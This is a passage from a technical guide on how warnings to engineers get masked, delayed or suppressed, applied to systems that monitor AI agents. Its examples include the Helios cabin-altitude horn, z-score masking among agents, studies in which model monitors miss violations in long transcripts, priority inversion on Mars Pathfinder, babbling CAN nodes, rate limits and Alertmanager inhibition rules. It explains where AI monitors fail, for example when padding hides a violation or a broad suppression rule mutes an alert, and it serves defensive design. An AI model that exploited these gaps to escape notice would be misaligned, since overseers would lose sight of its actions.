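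The horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet. Ninety-three seconds later, the captain radioed the airline's operations centre to report that the take-off configuration warning was on and that the equipment cooling had a problem. The engineer who had done the leak check came to the radio. He told police five days after the crash that he had asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation panel was set to automatic, and that the captain had replied by asking where the cooling circuit breakers were. The conversation ended less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded. Lack of oxygen had incapacitated the pilots, and the aircraft flew on autopilot to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone on board.

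The take-off warning system was working properly and gave no warning that morning. It still interfered, because pilots had come to associate the horn with take-off warnings. A component can therefore mask another's warning without sending a signal itself, and an investigator who looked only at the signals sent during the flight would miss the interference.

Someone who reasoned it through could work out which warning the horn was giving, because an aircraft in the air cannot be getting a warning about its take-off settings. In the terms of Xu's bound, the horn and the altimeter together contained the information. But the pilots had to make this inference while the problem that triggered the horn was depriving them of oxygen.

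The captain's radio message is strong evidence that he misread the horn. It is less certain that a separate sound would have saved the flight. AAIASB lists among the direct causes that the crew did not identify the reasons for two other signals, the master caution and an indication that the passengers' oxygen masks had deployed. Neither signal used the horn. During the investigation, FlightGlobal's *Similarity of alarm sounds highlighted as Greek accident probe focuses on failure* reported that Boeing had reminded crews about the two warnings but cautioned that the reminder did not mean confusion had caused the accident. The American regulator, the FAA, also blames poor checklist discipline, but says the accident called into question the assumptions that had allowed one horn to serve both purposes.

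Regulators first addressed the confusion by informing pilots. In a directive after the crash, the FAA told crews about improved procedures for interpreting the horn. Four years after the crash, *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009), a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, was still drawing attention to the problem. Reminders cost less than new equipment, but they work only if pilots remember them in an emergency. The accident eventually led to changes in the cockpit's design, according to the FAA.

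The same problem could arise in the online shop if the scanner and the test runner both reported "check failed". If 99 of the last 100 of these messages came from unreliable tests, the engineer would reasonably rerun the check and wait. A model reading the alerts would do no better if nothing else in its input identified the sender or the problem.

Distinct signals can help, as hospital alarms show. IEC 60601-1-8 now recommends auditory icons, which are sounds that suggest the problem, as a heartbeat might suggest a heart condition. In *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025) compared three icons with three older tonal alarms. Volunteers monitored four-minute scenarios with heart, oxygen and technical problems while doing a separate task. They responded more accurately to the icons, and the effect was large. But the volunteers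 had an easier job than nurses do, because they learned only three sounds just before the test, while nurses must remember many more on a noisy ward.

For AI monitors, the equivalent is a separate code for each type of problem, together with the name of the component that reports it. Adding these fields to a message takes little work. Updating the programs that read the messages takes more, because each program has to accept the new codes and each code needs a defined response. If every monitor uses its own format, it will also be harder for a sorting program to recognise two reports of the same problem. A code stays distinct only while its users reserve it for its purpose. The curl project's "critical" label stopped being useful once submitters put it on every report.

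### When one agent moves the baseline for another

A monitor often judges an agent by comparing it with others. Suppose a company runs nineteen agents. Nine log 9 errors an hour, nine log 11, and one logs 30. The monitor takes the mean of all nineteen, which is 11.1, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts spread, which is 4.7. It then gives each agent a score:

score = (agent's errors − mean) / standard deviation.

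The agent with 30 errors scores 4.0. The monitor flags anything above 3, so the engineer hears about it.

The company now adds a twentieth agent, which logs 60 errors an hour. The mean rises to 13.5 and the standard deviation to 11.9. The agent with 30 errors has not changed, but its score falls to 1.4, so the monitor no longer flags it. Statisticians call this masking too. The new agent scores 3.9, so the engineer gets one alert and has no reason to suspect a second problem.

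The engineer could remove the flagged agent and rerun the calculation, which would reveal the other one. That works only if the monitor flags one of them first. If the last two agents both logged 60 errors, each would score 2.9, and the monitor would flag neither. This is a serious weakness where agents share a model or a tool, because they are likely to go wrong in the same way at the same time.

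In small groups, the threshold can also be impossible to reach. In a group of n agents, no score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, because an extreme value raises the standard deviation that the monitor divides by. The limit for ten agents is 2.85, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would never flag any of them, however many errors an agent logged.

A more robust method replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. The median is the middle value when the counts are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle values, and for the twenty agents it is 11. The median absolute deviation is the median of the agents' distances from 11. Nine agents are at a distance of 0, nine at 2, one at 19 and one at 49, so it is 2. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of a bell curve, which gives 2.97. The agent with 30 errors is 19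 above the median, so it scores 19/2.97 = 6.4.

| Score of the agent that logs 30 errors | 19 agents | 20 agents, one logging 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Median and scaled median absolute deviation | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The agent with 60 errors has no effect on the robust score, and wouldn't even if it logged 6,000. But the method stops working when most of the group is faulty. Suppose an outside service fails, and of the twenty agents, six log 59 errors an hour, six log 61, and the eight healthy ones log 10. The median is now 59, and the healthy agents each score −16.5. A monitor that also flags unusually low counts, because a silent agent may have crashed, would flag all eight healthy agents and none of the twelve faulty ones. Flagging normal items because abnormal ones have moved the baseline is called swamping.

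The robust method also fails when more than half of the agents log the same number. If eleven of twenty agents log no errors, the median absolute deviation is 0, and scoring an agent with one error would require dividing by zero. Someone therefore has to choose a minimum spread for the monitor to use.

Giving each agent its own baseline avoids masking and swamping between agents. If a test agent logs 60 errors every hour because it runs failing tests all day, that rate is normal for that agent and doesn't affect the other agents' baselines. Separate baselines also catch a fault that doubles every agent's errors at once, which a comparison within the group would miss.

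Comparing each agent with its own past behaviour requires a history for each one. If hourly counts follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from ten of them is typically wrong by about a quarter, and a new model or assignment makes the old history unreliable. Gradual changes can also go unnoticed. If an agent's errors grow by 2 per cent a day and its baseline is calculated from the latest week, the errors double in 35 days without any single day looking unusual. A company could compare new agents with the group until they have enough history, and keep a fixed early baseline to check for slow drift.

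### Long transcripts and the models that read them

A model monitor usually works from a transcript, a record of what an agent did and what its tools returned. When several agents write to the same transcript, a monitor looking for one agent's mistake also has to read the others' routine output. Anthropic's classifier, mentioned in the previous section, did worse when it was given more of the transcript, but this changed the type of content as well as the amount.

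Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied record length more directly in *Paranoid Monitors*. They used records of an agent that reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They lengthened the records by inserting blocks of harmless email and file searches, and the longest ran to more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They paired each record containing a violation, such as a payment to a misspelt email address, with a harmless record that otherwise matched it. Seven of Anthropic's Claude models gave each record a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the gap between the average scores of the violating and harmless records.

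For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank almost to nothing in the longest records. In records above 30,000 tokens, the monitors tended to rate harmless records as more suspicious than harmful ones, rather than becoming less suspicious. In practice, a monitor that fails this way produces a stream of false alarms, so there is flooding as well as masking.

The experiment has two weaknesses. For three of the four types of violation, more than half the text in the longest records was padding. An agent that keeps searching files for no reason might look suspicious even in a short record, so some of the effect may come from the padding itself. The monitors' instructions also said that a lack of authorisation alone did not make an action suspicious. That may explain why the monitors were poor at catching some violations, such as a payment from the wrong budget, in records of every length.

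Longer inputs can also hurt performance without such complications. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) kept the tasks simple and changed only the length of the input. The report comes from Chroma, which sells software for retrieving relevant text. Performance fell unevenly as the input grew, so a company can't predict from such results how its own monitor will do and would have to test it at the lengths it will read.

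Finding the exact step where something went wrong is harder than deciding whether a record contains a problem. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. Language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tried to find both. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time.

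Zhang and colleagues divided the logs of one carefully built system into five bands, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. Accuracy fell as the logs grew, and for the exact step it was close to zero in the longest band. Part of this fall occurs because longer logs have more steps to choose from. A random guess finds the right step one time in 11 in an 11-step log and one time in 110 in a 110-step log, so the task gets harder even for a reader whose attention never fades. A model that read the whole log at once found the exact step in only about 4 per cent of cases, but it came within five steps in 43 per cent. Coming that close is still a large help to an engineer, who can then read eleven entries instead of a hundred.

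The answer key is also imperfect. In the first round, the three experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. *DoVer (2025)*, which repeated part of the experiment, identified 14 cases with uncertain labels. It also found that numbering the steps in the log, which takes almost no effort, and adding a short reminder of the experts' instructions raised accuracy noticeably, although accuracy stayed too low for practical use.

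Very short logs can be difficult to analyze too. *Who is Introducing the Failure? (2025)* tested a statistical method on logs from the same kind of system. Accuracy was lowest for logs of up to 11 steps, which gave the method too little context, and fell again for logs of 38 steps or more. Cutting a long log into very small pieces could therefore remove too much context.

Models can miss obvious errors even in short texts. Xu gave nine models short exchanges in which an assistant stated a customer's personal details, and some answers contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program identified every case, but the models averaged 60.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In a further test, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average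 from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, so most of them had lacked only an instruction to look for the error.

All the models named in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle longer records. The results are better evidence that monitors can fail in this way than of how long a record must be before a current monitor fails.

### Reading a long log in parts

When a log is split, a monitor reads less at a time but more in total. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a model that read the whole log at once used about 17,000 tokens per case. Reading it step by step took about 88,000 tokens and raised the model's accuracy at identifying the exact step where the mistake occurred from 4.4 to 7.9 per cent. The best result, 12.3 per cent, came from having the model read the whole log to name the responsible agent, then go step by step through that agent's actions to find the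 mistake. This used about 149,000 tokens, nearly nine times as many as reading the whole log once.

Each additional verdict also adds a chance of a false alarm. If harmless logs are cut into 20 pieces, and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of pieces with independent errors, it will flag at least one piece in about 18 per cent of the logs.

Splitting a log can separate two entries that reveal a problem only when read together. In one of Yang and colleagues' records, the user allows payments from the resort budget only, and the agent later pays from the dining budget. If a log is split into ten equal pieces and the two entries fall at random, they have a one in ten chance of landing in the same piece. Overlapping the pieces helps when the entries are close together, but not when an instruction comes at the start of the day and the violation at the end.

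Yang and colleagues tried to keep such connections by having one model extract the relevant facts from the full record into a ledger and a second model judge only the ledger. For most types of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points in the longest records. The weakest model gained little on the harder types, and a neutrally worded ledger sometimes left out what made a pattern look wrong. The extracting model also had instructions written for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only general ones. Xu found that naming what to check helps even in a short exchange, so the improvement cannot be credited to the ledger alone.

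Specific instructions can also lead a monitor to miss problems they don't cover, an effect Xu measured in a different setting. The monitor looked for differences between the responses to two runs of the same request, with another customer's data changed between runs. When it compared only the requested detail, it caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that detail but 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the response. When it compared the whole response, it caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean responses, because of harmless changes in wording between runs. Similarly, a ledger for payment errors could be very good at finding them but miss a leaked password on the next line.

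An index is less likely than a summary to lose an unexpected warning, because every original entry remains available. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes a design in which one program maps how the steps in a log influenced one another, and another checks the map for errors. A third uses the map to navigate the log and opens the original entries as it needs them. However, the first program still has to read the whole log to build the map, and if it overlooks the entry about the password, the third program has no particular reason to open that entry.

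## Warnings delayed by competition for a shared channel

Under contention, a warning arrives late or not at all because other components are using something it needs to reach its reader, such as a network connection, space in a log, or a lock, which lets only one program at a time use a shared file or list. The reader would understand the warning immediately on receiving it.

A network connection delays messages when demand exceeds its capacity, and a faster connection reduces that delay. A lock can also delay a warning, even on a computer that is idle most of the time, and upgrading to a faster computer may not help enough.

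### How a low-priority program can hold up a monitor

The operating systems of spacecraft, cars and similar machines usually give each program a priority and run the most urgent program that is ready. When a more urgent program becomes ready, it takes the processor and the interrupted program resumes later. Priority inversion happens when an urgent program has to wait for a less urgent one.

Suppose one processor runs a monitor at high priority, an agent at medium priority and a log writer at low priority. The monitor and the log writer both write to the alert log, which has a lock. The log writer needs the lock for 3 milliseconds (ms). The agent runs for 200 ms and never uses the log.

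| Time | Ordinary priorities | With priority inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The log writer takes the lock; the monitor wakes up, needs the lock and has to wait | The same |
| Just after 0 ms | The agent wakes up and takes the processor from the log writer | The log writer keeps the processor, because it now has the monitor's priority |
| 3 ms | The agent is still running | The log writer releases the lock, and the monitor records its warning |
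| 200 ms | The agent finishes, and the log writer resumes | |
| 203 ms | The log writer releases the lock, and the monitor records its warning | |

With ordinary priorities, the monitor waits about 203 ms for work that takes 3 ms. Three such agents in a row would raise this to 603 ms, and the wait has no upper limit if agents keep arriving. If the warning had to reach the log within 100 ms, both the log writer and the agent interfered with it, because removing either one's effect would have let it arrive in time.

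Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990), analysed the remedy in the right-hand column. A program that holds a lock runs at the priority of the most urgent program waiting for that lock, and returns to its own priority when it releases the lock. The rule also works along a chain, so if the log writer delays a backup program that is delaying the monitor, the log writer gets the monitor's priority. The disadvantage is that the agent has to wait for the log writer, even though the agent is nominally more urgent.

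A simpler remedy is to forbid interruptions while any program holds a lock. This also works here, but Sha and colleagues recommend it only when programs hold locks very briefly. Otherwise, even a monitor that never uses the log would have to wait for the log writer.

Priority inheritance limits the monitor's wait but doesn't eliminate it. Each less urgent program can delay the monitor for at most one stretch of locked work, and each lock can delay it at most once. With three less urgent programs and four locks, the monitor waits for at most three stretches, or 9 ms if each lasts 3 ms. The programs can also block one another permanently. Suppose the log writer locks the log and is about to lock the list of alerts when the monitor interrupts, locks the list and tries to lock the log. Each then holds the lock the other needs, and changing their priorities can't free them.

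Requiring every program to take locks in the same order prevents this deadlock. The paper's other method, the priority ceiling protocol, also prevents it and cuts the worst wait to a single stretch of locked work. It does this by refusing a request for a free lock when granting it could later delay a more urgent program. The operating system therefore needs an advance list of which programs may use which locks. Such a list is realistic for a spacecraft but much less realistic for agents that choose their own tools.

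### The Mars Pathfinder resets

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997, and a few days later its computer began to reset itself (Jones, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, 1997). Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, traced the sequence of events in an email, *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

The spacecraft exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection in cycles of an eighth of a second. A high-priority program distributed the data from each cycle, and one with even higher priority set up the next cycle. The weather instrument's program had a much lower priority and received its data through a message system that used a lock.

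The weather program took the lock, and several middle-priority programs interrupted it before it had finished releasing the lock. The distribution program then tried to deliver new weather data but had to wait for the lock while more middle-priority work ran. When the set-up program ran for the next cycle, it detected that distribution had not finished and declared an error, which reset the computer.

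Each reset ended the activities ground staff had commanded, and the spacecraft did not complete them until the next day. Jones wrote that the resets lost data, but Reeves says the data already collected survived.

The inversion delayed data rather than a warning, and the check detected the delay. But the error it raised identified only the delayed distribution program, not the weather program that held the lock or the middle-priority programs that kept the weather program from running. A timeout on a monitor of AI agents can similarly mislead an engineer into restarting the slow monitor, which leaves the cause of the delay in place.

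To find the cause, the engineers repeated the activities in a laboratory with a tool that recorded what each program did. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, and the inversion was then obvious. The operating system already offered priority inheritance, but its supplier, Wind River, had left it off for this kind of lock to improve performance. The setting affected every lock of that kind, not just the faulty one. Before switching it on, the team tested the system extensively and asked Wind River to analyse the side effects.

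The team had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it, and gave it a lower priority than the landing software. It occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data while the middle-priority programs were very busy, and on Mars data arrived faster than in any test. Tests can miss even a simple lock conflict. If the log writer in the earlier example takes the lock once a second in a quiet test, about one in 330 warnings sent at random moments will be sent while the lock is held. A test that sends a hundred warnings therefore has about a three in four chance of missing the conflict.

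Pathfinder's own design included a better defence than priority inheritance. Every program that used the instrument data, except the weather program, read it from a double buffer, in which the distribution program fills one copy while readers use another. A monitor can avoid the alert log's lock in the same way by writing to its own file, which the log server collects later.

### A component that never stops sending

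On a shared connection, a component that sends messages when it should not, which engineers call a babbling idiot, can do more damage than a slow one. Broster and Burns, in *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems*, count even one early message as babbling, because it can delay other messages longer than the designers allowed for.

Many cars use a connection called CAN, which ranks messages by number, lowest first. When several units start to send at once, each transmits its message's number one binary digit at a time while reading the wire. If any unit sends a 0, all of them read 0. Suppose two messages have the shortened numbers 0011 and 0101. Both units send 0, and then the first sends 0 and the second sends 1. The second unit reads 0, stops, and tries again later, while the first unit's message continues undamaged. The most urgent message has the lowest number, so it waits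 only for a message already being sent.

This ranking protects urgent messages from less urgent ones, but not from a unit that sends urgent messages without pause, since that unit wins every contest. CAN disconnects a unit that has too many transmission errors, but a babbling unit's messages may be free of errors. Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University and his co-authors point out that an attacker can also use this rule to disconnect healthy units by causing errors. Their defence places relays along the wire so that a guardian device can change the network's layout during an attack.

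A bus guardian is a device that protects a shared connection from the components attached to it. This is easy when every component sends at fixed times, because the guardian can connect each one only at those times. On CAN, components send when something happens, so the guardian has to work out when a message is due.

Broster and Burns propose a method for messages that repeat at regular intervals. Suppose a unit produces a message every 100 ms, and each one may queue for up to 10 ms. If the first message appears at 50 ms, the unit produced it between 40 and 50 ms, so the next cannot properly appear before 140 ms. If the next appears at 155 ms, the unit produced it no earlier than 145 ms, and the one after that is due no earlier than 245 ms. In general, if message i appears at time Nᵢ, the guardian estimates its earliest possible release as

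Sᵢ = max(Sᵢ₋₁ + T, Nᵢ − Q),

where T is the interval and Q the longest possible queueing time. A message that appears before Sᵢ₋₁ + T is early.

The guardian misses some early messages. In the example, if the unit really produced its first message at 50 ms, a rogue message at 141 ms would pass although nothing was due until 150 ms. But the error cannot exceed the 10 ms of queueing time, so designers can add it to their worst-case calculations. In a later paper, *An Analysable Bus-Guardian*, Broster and Burns found the added allowance small enough for practical use on CAN. The simple method also assumes that no message is late, and allowing for late messages widens the window.

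The protection a guardian gives also depends on where it is placed. A guardian attached to the connection as a separate unit can shut down a babbler only after a rogue message has gone out. If the guardian controls the babbler's transmitter, the babbler can transmit only when the guardian allows it. The guardian can also be the component's only link to the network, but then a broken guardian cuts off a healthy component. In every arrangement, a fault that affects both the guardian and the component can defeat the protection. Giving each its own clock prevents one fast clock from causing errors in both, but the clocks drift apart unless something synchronises them, and both devices then depend on whatever does so.

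AI agents rarely work at regular intervals, so a guardian for them cannot predict when a message is due, but it can limit how many messages each agent sends. The guardian has to sit outside the agent, because a prompt instruction to send fewer messages works only if the model follows it.

### Diagnosis over a congested network

On 2 June 2019, maintenance software at Google stopped the programs that control its network in several locations at once. Google Cloud (2019) attributes this to two misconfigurations and a software bug. The network ran without those programs for a few minutes, then lost much of its capacity in the eastern United States and elsewhere.

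An alert reached engineers two minutes after the failure began, so the original warning was not delayed. But the tools they needed to find the cause had to compete for the congested network and failed. Google's backup plans, which included sending engineers to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less critical traffic, also took time to use. The engineers identified the cause at 13:01, 76 minutes after the failure started, and full service returned at 16:10. Google says the failed tools significantly hampered debugging but does not estimate how many of the 76 minutes were due to them.

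Google's monitoring was also affected. Its statistics for customers' direct network links were inconsistent, and the company could only estimate how much traffic some of them had lost. An average of 8.4 per cent of customers' logins to Google's monitoring product failed.

In a statement quoted by Data Center Frontier, Google says that during the outage its systems correctly dropped larger flows that could tolerate delay to preserve smaller, more urgent ones. That rule suits someone loading a web page, but it could also drop a large log that an engineer needs to diagnose the outage, because the log resembles a bulk transfer. Google does not say whether this happened to its tools, but a company that ranks traffic by size should check how its network treats its own diagnostic data.

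### How logs limit and drop messages

A log server limits how many messages it accepts so that bursts don't overload it. The simplest limit counts all messages together, whatever their content. If the shop's log accepts 1,000 messages every 30 seconds and the test agent sends 1,000 in the first four seconds, the server discards everything for the next 26 seconds, including the scanner's password warning if it arrives then.

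A separate limit for each source avoids this. One common design gives each source a store of permits, and each message uses one. If the store holds b permits and refills at r a second, a source can get at most

b + rt

messages through in t seconds. With a store of 100 permits and a refill of five a second, an agent that babbles for a minute gets 400 messages into the log, no matter how many thousands it sends. This works as a bus guardian for components with no timetable.

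Warnings can still be lost when the server limits each source separately. If the scanner runs as part of the test agent's program, the server may count both as one source, and the agent can use up the scanner's permits. A monitor can also use up its own permits during an incident by sending hundreds of routine progress messages before a warning, so it needs separate limits for routine messages and warnings.

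Messages that exceed the limit usually wait in a buffer, which can fill up if the network is slow. The logging program then has to drop the newest messages, drop the oldest, or make the senders wait. Dropping the newest preserves the start of an incident but loses what follows, while dropping the oldest may delete the first warning. Making senders wait loses nothing at first, but the monitor may stop checking while it waits to write. For a monitor that watches agents, it is safer to drop routine entries, keep a small separate buffer for warnings, and count what was dropped so that someone can detect the loss.

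### Agents that share keys, files and machines

In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured or described contention among AI agents. None of the work below measured how long a warning took to arrive or counted how many warnings were lost, so its relevance to monitors is an inference.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran eleven coding agents at once on a single API key, the credential through which a program uses a company's model. Providers limit how many requests and tokens each key can use per minute. Three agents failed after connection errors, each having used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they report no rerun to test this.

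They then built a proxy, a program that coordinates requests between the agents and the model. On a simulated API, in runs with ten or more agents, 73 to 100 per cent of agents failed without the proxy and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, since any error that was not retried ended that agent's run. In tests with real models on local machines, which queue requests themselves, all ten agents finished with or without the proxy.

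Retrying failed requests centrally, rather than having each agent retry its own, mattered most. Seven of 11 simulated agents died without central retries, and 9 died with only a cap on simultaneous requests. The complete system lost none in that comparison but lost 18 per cent in the main test of the same scenario, so differences of one or two agents may be due to chance. Central retries help because agents whose requests fail together can collide again if they retry separately. *ToolSched* (2026) points out that people who share a server notice when it is busy and can talk to one another. An agent that doesn't know why its command failed may keep retrying and make the congestion worse.

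A proxy can itself block or delay requests from a monitor that uses the same key. When at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, HiveMind's proxy refuses all requests for 10 seconds, including any from a monitor, whatever their priority. It then lets one request through as a trial. Among requests of equal priority, the proxy favours those that use the fewest tokens. Monitors often read long transcripts, so their requests would tend to come last.

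Raising the priority of an agent that holds a lock may not make it release the lock sooner. Sha and colleagues assume that a program keeps working until it releases its lock, so a higher priority makes it finish sooner. But an agent may lock a file and then wait a minute for a model's reply, and more processor time does not shorten that wait. The agent should instead copy the file, work out what to write without holding the lock, and take the lock only to write the result.

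That approach needs a check that nobody has changed the file in the meantime. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. An edit based on an earlier reading of a file overwrote newer content unless the tool compared versions, which only Claude Code's own file-writing tool did. So if a monitor adds a warning to a shared notes file after an agent has read the file, the agent's next edit could erase the warning.

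Li and colleagues also compared agents with operating systems, mostly by reading documentation and code rather than running experiments. They found no agent counterpart for any of six standard ways to account for and limit resources, and none for three of five scheduling mechanisms. However, a company can add its own limits outside the agent.

A machine that runs agents can also have more than one bottleneck. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions at increasing rates and found that processor time limited a software repair benchmark, while disk writes limited another coding benchmark. Reserving processor time for the shop's scanner would therefore help little if the agents were saturating the disk that the scanner reads from.

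A warning may also be delayed because the agent it is addressed to is busy. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a design in which a notification interrupts an agent only after its running tool calls finish. If the library agent has just started a ten-minute test run, a message telling it to stop could wait ten minutes. A warning about something irreversible should go to a program that can end the tool call directly.

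### Quotas, reserved capacity and priority

Suppose a model API accepts 60 requests a minute. Ten agents send 10 requests a minute each, and a monitor sends 5 in a quiet minute, 20 during an incident and 100 if it malfunctions. The table compares five rules for allocating the API's capacity, assuming that under first come, first served, the same fraction of each sender's requests gets through.

| Rule | Monitor, quiet minute (needs 5) | Monitor, incident (needs 20) | Agents, quiet minute | Agents, faulty monitor |
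|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 2.9 | 10 | 57 | 30 |
| Equal quota per source | 5 | 5.5 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 requests reserved for the monitor | 5 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict priority for the monitor | 5 | 20 | 55 | 0 |
| Priority for the monitor, up to 20 requests | 5 | 20 | 55 | 40 |

Equal quotas contain a babbling agent, but they also slow down a monitor that suddenly has more to do. A monitor that needs 60 requests to read an incident would take 11 minutes at its quota, compared with one minute if it had the whole API. *Justitia* (2025) notes that agents running many tasks in parallel also finish later when each is held to its fair share. Quotas also shrink as the number of sources grows. If the ten agents start 90 helpers and each counts as a source, the monitor's share falls from 5.5 requests a minute to 0.6. HiveMind gives each agent a token budget, and its proxy stops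 an agent entirely once it uses up that budget. If a monitor ran as one of those agents, the proxy would stop it during a long incident, when it has the most to read.

Reserved capacity has the same drawbacks as reserved places in a review queue. Here it leaves 15 requests unused in each quiet minute. The company can lend those requests to agents if it can reclaim them quickly.

Strict priority wastes no capacity, but it lets a faulty high-priority monitor take over the whole API, just as CAN lets a babbling unit take over the bus. It can also starve the lowest-priority requests, including those from other monitors. *Autellix* (2025) describes this risk for long, low-priority programs. *Chimera* (2026) partly remedies it by counting how many scheduling rounds have passed over a request and temporarily moving the request to the front once the count exceeds a threshold. A company could do the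 same for its less urgent monitors, although the threshold would have to be low enough for their requests to move up before their deadlines.

Priority with a cap works best in this example. Delaying the agents to make room is often harmless. *ToolSched* observes that a model API sets no deadline for an agent to return a tool's result, so a scheduler can postpone the tool call. The cap still has to work on a bad day, and the company has to assign priorities itself, because agents could otherwise mark every request urgent, as curl's submitters did with their reports.

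Even a correctly ranked request may have to wait for requests already in progress. Suppose the API handles five requests at once and each agent's reply takes two minutes. If the five replies started at random times, a monitor with top priority waits 20 seconds on average for one to finish. If they started together, it could wait nearly two minutes. Keeping one of the five places empty for the monitor removes that wait but reduces the agents' capacity by a fifth when the API is busy.

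## Warnings ranked or switched off by rule

Suppression means that a rule, person or agent holds a warning back or switches it off. Unlike the accidental delays on a crowded network, it is deliberate, and it is often justified. When one network switch breaks, a hundred machines behind it may each report a lost connection, but the engineer only needs to know about the switch. Suppression becomes interference when it also blocks a warning that someone needed.

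### Four kinds of rule

The online shop could suppress warnings in four ways, which differ mainly in how a warning gets back to the engineer.

| Rule | Example in the online shop | When the engineer can see the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent filter | The sorting program discards all password reports about the test folder | After someone removes the filter |
| Temporary silence | Disk alerts stop for two hours of maintenance | After two hours, if the problem persists |
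| Inhibition | A "log server down" alert hides alerts about missing log entries | When the server alert ends, if the problem persists |
| Ranking | Password warnings go ahead of failed tests | At once, if the engineer gets that far down the queue |

A permanent filter suits warnings that can never need action. A scanner's reports about a test folder are worthless while the folder contains only dummy passwords, but they matter once an agent copies a real password into it. By then, nobody may remember the filter.

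Ranking deletes nothing, but it can keep a warning from being read in time. The shop's engineer can open only sixty items before the 17:00 release, so anything ranked lower goes unread until after it. Ranking is safe only when the reader can finish the list in time or when the unread items can all wait until the next day.

### Grouping, inhibition and silences in Alertmanager

Prometheus is a free program that collects measurements from computers and raises alerts. Its companion program, Alertmanager, determines which alerts are sent to an engineer by email or pager. The Prometheus documentation page *Alertmanager* describes three ways to reduce the number of notifications.

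Grouping combines similar alerts. Suppose a network fault stops half the copies of a service from reaching their database, and each copy raises its own alert. Alertmanager can group the hundreds of alerts by name and by cluster (a set of machines that work together) and send one notification that still shows which copies are affected. This loses little information if the group contains only one kind of problem. If the company groups by cluster alone, a password warning could be one line among three hundred about the database.

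Inhibition mutes some alerts while another is firing, following rules that the company writes in a configuration file. A silence lasts for a set time and mutes all alerts that fit a description. An engineer can create one from a web page.

Alertmanager also has an optional limit on the number of active alerts with the same name. Once a name reaches its limit, Alertmanager drops new alerts with that name but still processes repeats of those already active. With a limit of 100, a fault that fills the disks of 100 test machines would reach the limit for "disk full". If the log server's disk then filled, Alertmanager would not notify anyone. Alertmanager counts the alerts it drops, so an engineer can find out that some are missing, but the count doesn't show which machines they came from.

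### A cluster alert that hides an intrusion

Prometheus's example of inhibition is an alert that an entire cluster is unreachable. While it fires, Alertmanager can mute all other alerts about that cluster. This makes sense for alerts that the outage causes, but "all other alerts" also includes alerts with other causes.

Suppose the shop's servers form one cluster. At 14:00 a network fault cuts the monitoring system off from the cluster, and an alert called ClusterUnreachable fires until 16:00. Customers and intruders can still reach the servers by another route. At 14:05 a stranger logs in to the customer database with the leaked password. The login service, which runs elsewhere, raises an alert called UnknownLogin, labelled with the cluster's name. Alertmanager mutes this alert because it concerns the unreachable cluster. The stranger leaves after ten minutes and the alert ends, so Alertmanager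 has nothing to send at 16:00, and the engineer who repairs the network never learns of the login.

A narrower rule lists the alerts that it may hide:

```
inhibit_rules:
  - source_matchers:
      - alertname="ClusterUnreachable"
    target_matchers:
      - alertname=~"ServiceUnreachable|DatabaseUnreachable"
    equal: ["cluster"]
```

The source is the alert that triggers the rule, and the targets are the alerts the rule hides. The last line requires both to come from the same cluster. To decide whether an alert should be a target, the company can ask whether an unreachable cluster would produce it by itself. It would produce ServiceUnreachable, but not an alert about an unknown login.

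The narrower rule still hides the alert if a service fails for an unrelated reason during the outage. That matters less, because the service will probably still be down at 16:00, and the engineer will get the alert then. Inhibition generally delays alerts about lasting faults but can completely hide brief events, which are the subject of many security alerts.

Muting a service's alerts during an outage is also safer when no customers are affected. O'Reilly's *Chapter 19. Alertmanager* gives the example of muting them when the service's data centre is failing but receiving no traffic, so the service's failure there harms nobody. If some customers are still using the data centre, the service's alert may contain information that the data centre alert does not.

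A small configuration mistake can make a rule hide far more alerts than intended. Grafana, another monitoring program, supports the same kind of rule. According to Grafana's *Inhibition rules*, leaving out the line that begins "equal" lets a source alert anywhere hide every matching target alert, so an outage in a test cluster could mute alerts about the live shop. Grafana also treats a label missing from both alerts as equal, so adding "region" to that line doesn't narrow the rule if neither alert has a region label.

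In *Query on Inhibit rules*, an online discussion, a user complained that an alert about a router was hiding valid alerts. The rule hid any alert marked "warning" while an alert marked "critical" was active with the same values for three labels. The reply recommended naming the particular alert to hide. Severity is a poor basis for hiding alerts because the more severe of two problems may not have caused the other.

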